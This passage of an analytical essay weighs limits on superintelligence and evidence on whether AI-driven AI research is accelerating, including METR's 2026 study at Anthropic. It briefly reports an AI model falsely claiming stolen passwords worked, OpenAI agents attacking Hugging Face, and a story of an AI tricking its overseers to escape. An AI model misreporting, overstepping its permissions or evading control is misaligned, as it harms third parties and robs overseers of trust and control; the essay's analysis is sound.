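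They disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin. God tosses it and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so

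P(heads | first ten rooms) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101.

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Seeing the number exactly cancels that advantage, so heads and tails each end up at 50%.

The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. It therefore makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, since that would produce vastly more such observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if other evidence favoured its being extremely hard by a trillion trillion to one. This is a very strong conclusion to draw from one's own existence. The assumption also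 implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does.

On the self-sampling assumption, evidence about how easily intelligence evolves has to come from the details of Earth's history. We were bound to find that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. Octopuses use tools and remember well, yet our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence independently. These cases count against the idea that it took an incredible fluke to get from the first nervous systems to a crow's brain. The origin of nervous systems, or the step from crow-level to human intelligence, could still have been a fluke.

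The timing of our evolution also limits how many flukes it is likely to have required. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that have succeeded by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Earth took about 4.4 billion years out of 5.5 billion, which gives 0.8ⁿ. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as we did, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom report from Robin Hanson's work. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, so a long series of flukes is unlikely. Under the same model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model doesn't show how unlikely each step was.

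Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution, but not severely. That seems right, but the argument matters less than it did in 2012. Engineers have since built machines that converse, write software and prove theorems, and no selection effect guaranteed that they would. Evolution's success was also evidence only that minds like ours are feasible. The limits on brains are better evidence that minds could exceed ours.

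### How far physics would let AI go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to estimate how much further AI can improve. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software quality. If a new program gets the same result with half the operations, effective compute has doubled.

For software, Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. It assumed, before GPT-6 existed, that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If AI learned as much from each operation as the brain does, that would be a gain of 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12, or a trillionfold gain.

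The figure for chips is better supported. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, the maximum is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a little over 6 orders of magnitude. Making more chips and powering them with the sunlight that reaches the Earth would add about 5 more. The sum is 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 if someone captured all the sun's energy.

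Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the software figure is the midpoint of a range that depends on guesswork. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the improvement from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to GPT-4 at about 7 orders of magnitude. Even if software improved by only half as many orders of magnitude as Forethought estimates, that would be most of another such jump without better chips. Nobody can say how much ability a trillionfold increase would produce. It might produce a mind far more intelligent than Einstein, or one that is somewhat better at everything and extremely cheap to run. Forethought also sets aside laws, lack of money and shortages of skilled workers, any of which could stop progress long before physical limits did.

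### Problems too large to search

Even a mind far more intelligent than ours would be unable to solve some problems, because the work they require grows exponentially with their size. A delivery driver with 20 stops can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and with 60 stops there are more possible trips than atoms in the observable universe. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a computer a million times faster can increase n by only about 20 in the same time. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that many important problems have no method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

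People who work on problems with exponentially many possible solutions rarely need the best one. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route. They could do this because a good search method ignores nearly all the bad routes. Real problems also tend to have more structure than the worst cases that theorists construct. People have designed aeroplanes and scheduled railways despite exponential growth in the number of options, so that growth doesn't rule out a machine that does these things better.

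Complexity is a much stronger barrier where only an exact answer will do. A guess at an encryption key is worthless if a single bit is wrong, and a good modern cipher has so many possible keys that no computer could try them all. Unless the cipher has an undiscovered weakness, a superintelligence couldn't break it either. It could still read the messages if it found a bug in the phone that displays them or persuaded the owner to hand over the password, as human spies usually do.

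### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos limits prediction even when the calculations are easy, because small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works this out for a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks.

Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose that the ball's path passes a distance b from the centre of a disk, and that it strikes the surface at an angle θ. Then

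b = R sin θ, so a small error db in aim gives an error in angle of dθ = db / (R cos θ).

The ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ. It then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, and by that point the error in its position has become at least

2L dθ ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db.

After N bounces, the error in the ball's predicted position has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to about half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 cm after 12. By then the ball might hit the next disk squarely or miss it altogether. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the starting position and speed much more precisely, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path much further.

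Better instruments would let a mind predict only a little further ahead. If the best human engineer could place a bouncing ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre, her prediction would be a centimetre out after about six bounces. A machine with atomic precision would be 10,000 times more accurate but could predict only about twice as far. Sotala quotes a similar argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who concluded that limits on prediction place a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions.

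But good pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table, as Heninger himself observes, so they don't need to predict twelve bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which swings chaotically but can stay upright if it is vibrated rapidly at the right frequency. The same essay argues that the argument from chaos would also show that people can't make plans.

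Chaotic systems also have features that remain predictable. Months ahead, we can forecast that March in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain on a given day. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepts that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but argues that intelligence has diminishing returns in such systems.

How much a smarter mind could gain depends on how many useful regularities people have missed. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues, fairly, that there is no good reason to assume few are left, but no measurement, in the paper or elsewhere, shows that many are. Controlling a system also requires a means of acting on it, which predicting it does not. To steady a pendulum you need a motor attached to it, and to steer an economy you need a central bank or an army. An AI that gets round unpredictability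 by controlling things must therefore already have some power, or find a way to get it.

### What thinking cannot supply

Some facts can be learned only by observation, however intelligent the reasoner. If a million chemicals each either harm the liver or don't, and nothing about one helps to predict another, learning all the answers takes a million tests. Many scientists therefore doubt that a machine could get far ahead of laboratory experiments by reasoning alone.

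Yudkowsky challenged this intuition in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flash in patterns, with a new pattern about once a decade. After studying the patterns for many generations, people work out that they live in a simulation, how physics works in the world outside it, and how to trick the slow-thinking beings who run it. Those beings barely notice before they lose control. The slow beings represent us, and the civilisation inside the simulation represents a fast AI. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

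The story is right that people extract far less from their data than the data contain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that experimenters had spent half a century collecting, and it found regularities that nobody had been able to write down. The webcam example is weaker, because Einstein's and Newton's predictions for a falling apple differ by around one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could detect. The machine could think of general relativity, but it would need other observations to know that it was true. The author also decided that the patterns in the story held enough information to work everything out, but whether the existing data on Alzheimer's disease hold enough depends on the biology.

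A cleverer scientist can also choose better experiments. Suppose that exactly one of a million samples contains a virus. Testing them one by one could take almost a million tests. A cleverer scientist could mix material from half the samples and test the mixture to learn which half contains the virus. Repeating this with the half that contains it would find the sample in 20 tests. But if each test takes a week, the search still takes 20 weeks.

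The need for experiments varies by subject. Sotala expects that an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without contact with the outside world, and could learn a lot about people from their online conversations. He thinks physics would probably need new experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts slower gains in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics.

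### Waiting for the rest of the world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it, and adopting those products, which is much slower. Factories took some forty years to get the main benefits of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and banks are slower still, since mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want proof. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at some of the skills that matter. They predict that it won't be meaningfully better than a good team of human forecasters at predicting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is noise.

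Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more optimistic, but he too thinks that other bottlenecks limit what intelligence can achieve. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he applied the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence, asking how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of pilots and few planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei names several things that could limit the returns to intelligence in the same way, including the speed of cells and machines, missing data, chaos, and laws. He still expected powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

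A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how such bottlenecks work. If a fraction s of a project must go at its old speed while the rest goes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

A drug might take ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI did the other four years of work a thousand times faster, that work would take a day and a half, but the trials would still take six years, so development overall would be only 1.7 times faster. With the same AI, a one-year software project with only two weeks of unavoidable waiting would be about 25 times faster.

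The fraction s isn't fixed, though. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach patients. If better research raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same trials would deliver five times as many drugs, even if no patient recovered faster. Rules that cause delays can also be changed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that American regulators met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they have to announce such meetings 15 days in advance. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round more and more bottlenecks over time. This is plausible, but it changes the claim from what AI could do to how long it would take.

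Defenders of the core argument also reply that an AI could be dangerous without being unlimited, because it only has to outdo us. When Garry Kasparov played chess against the world in 1999, four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov couldn't calculate the game to the end either, but he won. Slow adoption also restrains only those who wait for permission. It would delay an AI that sells software to hospitals but do little to delay one that breaks into their computers, and hospitals that take months to install a security update would be easier to break into.

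Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will have AI too. The fair comparison is between a machine and people using the best tools they can control, and that gap is smaller than the one between a machine and an unaided human. This argument holds only as long as people can trust their tools and adopt them about as fast as attackers do.

### Mathematics, software and the laboratory

Results from 2025 and 2026 fit this picture of uneven returns. Progress has been very fast in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method until then, which dated from 1969. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying it out. That July, an experimental DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International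 Mathematical Olympiad, and the competition's graders marked its answers. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for one of the many open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, verified it.

None of these results required trust in the company that announced them. A claim as large as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem takes longer to settle. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, won't consider paying until a published proof has stood for at least two years. Even in mathematics, the subject with the fewest bottlenecks, people set the pace of acceptance, although an AI could use a theorem without waiting for the prize.

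Feedback in cybersecurity takes seconds, because a program either breaks or it doesn't. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, along with 18 real ones. In January 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, released fixes for twelve flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had found with AI. The maintainers had good reason to reject false alarms, so their fixes are good independent evidence that the flaws were real. People had been searching that code for decades, so these discoveries make it hard to believe that human experts had already found nearly everything worth finding.

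Finding a security flaw is not enough to gain power. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. The group got into only a few, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. This is Anthropic's own account, and later models are much more capable, but the case illustrates that an attacker's success depends on the target as well as the attacker's skill.

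Progress in biology has been slower, and every important result has required laboratory experiments. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked, which is remarkable, but neither the model nor the scientists could tell in advance which ones would. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that their own system, GPT-5 connected to an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. It chose its own experiments and learned from each round, consistent with the reply about better experiments, but it still needed about 36,000 reactions.

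Progress is slowest in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, and to choose the protein it targets. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. The trial had only 71 patients, too few to settle whether the drug works. However clever its designers are, a larger trial will take years.

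### What extra intelligence is worth

The sceptics' four limits are real, but none of them shows that human intelligence is near the ceiling. Exponential search is infeasible for mice, humans and superintelligences alike, yet humans achieve far more than mice. To show that we are near the ceiling, a critic would have to establish that people have already found most of the good approximations, controllable systems and patterns in existing data. The recent results in mathematics and software security suggest that they haven't. Claim 2 is therefore well supported as a claim about what is possible, although nobody knows how far above us the ceiling is in any particular field.

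Claim 4 needs more care because its usual evidence, our own species, is complicated. People with brains about as large as ours lived 100,000 years ago, and for most of the time since then they were scattered foragers with stone tools. They had almost none of our power despite having nearly all of our intelligence. Most of our power came from farming, writing, trade and institutions, which took thousands of years to build up. An AI could inherit all of that at once by reading what we have written. But its power would also depend on other resources, such as computers, money, laboratories, and people willing to do as it asked. Greater intelligence might help a great deal in attacking badly defended software, but hardly at all when the next step is to wait for a clinical trial to end.

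## Whether AI that improves AI leads to an intelligence explosion

By late 2026, AI was clearly helping to improve AI, as claim 3 of the core argument says it can. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were using their companies' models to write code, run experiments and monitor training. Few people dispute the claim in this modest form. People disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and about how far such a process could go.

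### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than us at designing machines could design still better ones, and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But he did not show how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design, and his conclusion depends on both. If each improvement were smaller than the last, the machines could keep getting better but never get far above our level.

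In 2010 David Chalmers set the argument out as three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at the human level.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He allowed that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process at any stage. He defended premise 2 by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI with a method they can keep improving, such as programming or machine learning. He based premise 3 on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

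Most of the argument depends on that thesis. Suppose that intelligence can be meaningfully measured as a number, and that each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 rounds, intelligence has grown about 117-fold. If the gains instead halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

### Thorstad's objections

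Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then grow as fast as an explosion requires. He points out that the usual assumptions about growth are extreme. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and it reached infinity in 2026, a year in which the actual population is a little over eight billion.

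Thorstad expects slower growth mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold.

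People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all of this. Even if ideas get harder to find, progress slows only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate, and they expect AI to supply that effort. The objection therefore depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement needs.

Thorstad also argues that the part of a process that is hardest to improve limits how fast the whole can advance, and that chips are approaching physical limits. The reply about physical limits is that they determine where growth stops, which the rough estimates in the previous section put far above present systems. The argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, and most of the recent dispute is about one of them, the computers that researchers need for experiments.

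His remaining objection is that growth in the inputs does not produce proportional growth in intelligence. Doubling every two years for fifty years makes hardware about 33 million times better, but it would be strange to call the machines 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat computing power and intelligence as the same quantity. It is a weaker objection to the growth models that economists now use, because most of them measure how efficiently software uses computers rather than intelligence.

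### The returns parameter

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of computers can do. Let C be the total research that has ever gone into improving it, and suppose that

S = Cʳ.

The returns parameter r is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of C. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research done each day, so C grows at rate S.

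To double S, the AI researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but AI does that research twice as fast. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The results for a few values of r, with the length of the first doubling as the unit of time, are:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
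|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

When r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. For r = 1.2 the times form a shrinking series with a finite sum,

1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2.

All further doublings together would take about nine times as long as the first of them. If the first took six months, software efficiency would become infinite after about four years and seven months.

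Since nothing real becomes infinite, r cannot stay at 1.2. It has to fall as the easy improvements run out, and the acceleration ends by the time r reaches 1. Forethought guesses that software can improve by another 12 orders of magnitude, which would allow about 40 doublings. If r dropped below 1 after five of them, AI would become 32 times as efficient in a short burst and then improve more and more slowly. We could tell from today's r whether an explosion could start, but not how large it would be.

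In Thorstad's example of chips, capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while yearly research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If cumulative research grew at the same rate, r for chips, the number of capacity doublings per doubling of cumulative research, was about 5. So ideas can become much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Chip progress still did not become explosive, because better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them or the factories that made them.

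Estimates for AI software are closer to 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r from past progress in several kinds of software, getting about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought guessed that r would be about 1.2 when AI took over AI research, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that this change would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and 20% likely that it would produce more than ten.

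These estimates can't settle whether r is above 1. Outsiders have to infer research effort from things like staff numbers, and at AI companies the numbers of researchers and computers grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

### Whether experiments need more computers

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes computing power. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but the same number of computers, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

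Economists describe this kind of situation with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. Let L be research labour and K be computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If they matter equally, the rate of research is

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each input is essential, and even unlimited labour can raise F only to 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −1 the limit is twice the present rate, while with ρ = −0.2 it is 32 times. Both values describe inputs that replace each other poorly, and yet the first would rule out anything worth calling an explosion and the second would not.

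In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading developers to try to estimate how easily AI companies could replace labour with computing power, or the reverse. The two were easy to interchange in one version of their model but hardly interchangeable in another, which accounted for how much larger the biggest experiments had become. The data were too sparse to choose between the versions.

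People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers choose better experiments, test ideas on small models first and write more efficient software, so each experiment needs less computing time. But some improvements that work on small models fail on large ones, and the large models keep growing.

Company reports suggest that computing power does limit research. In September, OpenAI warned that computing power could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks eased, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Later in the year, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports median answers of 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If people answer such questions sensibly, the researchers valued a given share of computing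 power more than the same share of staff.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering within a company 1.6-fold, but overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments also need computers, and some progress comes from training larger models on more data.

The growth model can account for this. Suppose that doubling software efficiency multiplies the rate of research by only 2^φ, where φ is less than 1 because computers, people or anything else limits it. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − φ) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r × φ is greater than 1. If φ is 0.5, even r = 1.8 is too low. The loop could also accelerate before AI does all the research, if r × φ is greater than 1 by then.

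### Ord on the time each round takes

The philosopher Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models like this one make infinite growth look easier than it is. They treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately sped up the next. But there is a delay, which Ord calls the generation time, between one AI system and the better one it helps to build.

If each round of AI improving AI takes three months, there are only four rounds a year, and capability after four rounds is finite however large each improvement is. Infinite growth in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so the length of a round has to shrink towards zero. But training a large model takes weeks or months, and computers can do only a limited amount of computation in a day. Ord expects that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when nobody could shorten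 the rounds any further.

He also shows that faster-than-exponential growth need not head for infinity at all. Write A for capability and let it grow at a rate f(A) that depends on its present level. The time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from today's level upwards without limit.

The integral is finite for f(A) = A², so the model predicts a date at which capability becomes infinite. If f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite and there is no such date, but capability still grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 2, it would be about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and over a million after three. The usual models exclude this case because f is a power of A in them.

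Ord's argument rules out infinite progress but leaves much of the danger, since AI that improved tenfold every three months would still change faster than any parliament could respond. He also notes that models based on efficiency describe a labour explosion, in which a company gets vastly more AI workers of the same ability. He suspects that this understates what could happen, because the workers could also try to make their successors more intelligent.

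### What divided Hanson and Yudkowsky

The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson on Overcoming Bias was mainly about where an intelligence explosion would happen, rather than whether it would. Yudkowsky thought a single project could build an AI that rewrote its own code and went from harmless to unstoppable within weeks or even hours, while the rest of the world carried on as before. He reasoned from how the process would work, arguing that evolution had turned an ape's brain into ours with fairly few changes and that no earlier process of improvement had been able to redesign itself.

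Hanson reasoned from economic history. Growth had sped up enormously when people took up farming and again when they built factories, and he thought machine intelligence could cause another such jump, after which the economy might double every few weeks. But the earlier jumps had spread across many communities and firms, which copied, bought and sold one another's improvements. He saw no reason why one AI project should outgrow everyone else combined when it could gain so much by trading with them. The two men also disagreed about method. Yudkowsky took an inside view, forecasting from a model of the case itself, while Hanson took an outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out.

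Events so far have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. AI development has needed billions of dollars' worth of computers, and several companies have stayed close together at the front, which looks closer to what Hanson expected. But he also expected progress to come from many specialised tools and a slow accumulation of knowledge, and instead one general training method has worked for essays, software and mathematics. These events cannot settle the debate, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that can do AI research itself.

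### A test of whether progress has accelerated

If AI were already speeding up its own development, we might expect measures of AI progress to start rising faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested this with four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, an index built from the unusual programming tasks in WeirdML, and the time horizon compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, here 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

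Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on some date. To avoid rewarding curves for fitting the past too closely, Epoch fitted them to only the early data and scored their predictions for later models. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit best, one for older models and a second, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Its tasks allow few attempts and no outside tools, and they had not been a target of recent training. The three measures that accelerated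 consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

This is evidence of acceleration but hardly of feedback. A good human idea would make a straight line steeper once, when the new method arrives, while a self-sustaining process should make it steeper repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its index to April 2024, when language models could do little AI research.

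### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from a study that METR conducted at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of training and spending, and surveys of its staff. METR also held about 15 interviews, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the report at length.

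METR compared the growth of Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also allowing for problems with the index, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

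METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considered that figure very uncertain. They also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, and staff said that AI working alone had contributed much less.

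The 80% figure matters more than the 1.9 figure for judging feedback, but it is much harder to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including the analysis of several bottlenecks and how much of the progress came from computing power, data and better methods. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study.

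Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models. It also criticised Anthropic's public risk report in August, which it found had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

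The more public evidence is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. When METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work, its own staff, who knew about that result, gave lower figures than any other group.

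Counts of code are more objective but still hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that the company's researchers were more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note pointed out that a team might test many more ideas without finding good ones more often.

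The 1.9 may also have explanations that have little to do with AI doing research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not rule out a large contribution from AI. METR itself warned that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

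The study is still some evidence. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration but changed its mind after seeing the private data. As a result, several forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner. But people outside Anthropic can be much more certain that progress in its models sped up than about why it did.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

In mid-November, OpenAI published its own figures on the share of research tasks that its agents could complete alone. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may have come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

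Use grew even more. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, eleven times as much as in May. OpenAI's models do not seem to have improved dramatically faster, as they should have if research effort translated directly into progress. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's progress since August 2025 was 16.4 points a year on its version of Epoch's index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measured at the frontier from late 2024. That is about 17% faster, but the two figures come from different versions of the index.

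OpenAI's researchers also credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models, though some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Ideas are only part of research, but much of the agents' work may speed up tasks that never limited its pace.

Naam uses the same data to argue that tests exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine, while projections from test scores give a figure more than thirty times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing programmers who are new to the project, and an expert on the project could be up to ten times faster. Short task lengths could still grow quickly, but Naam finds that those at OpenAI grew much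 more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's 17% and Anthropic's 90% don't strictly contradict each other. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, much of it before reasoning models had their full effect, while OpenAI compared itself with an industry trend that already included that effect. OpenAI also paused some of its training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Still, if AI research done by AI could already double the pace of progress on its own, we would expect a clearer sign of it at OpenAI, which uses it just as eagerly.

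### What would show that the speed-up sustains itself

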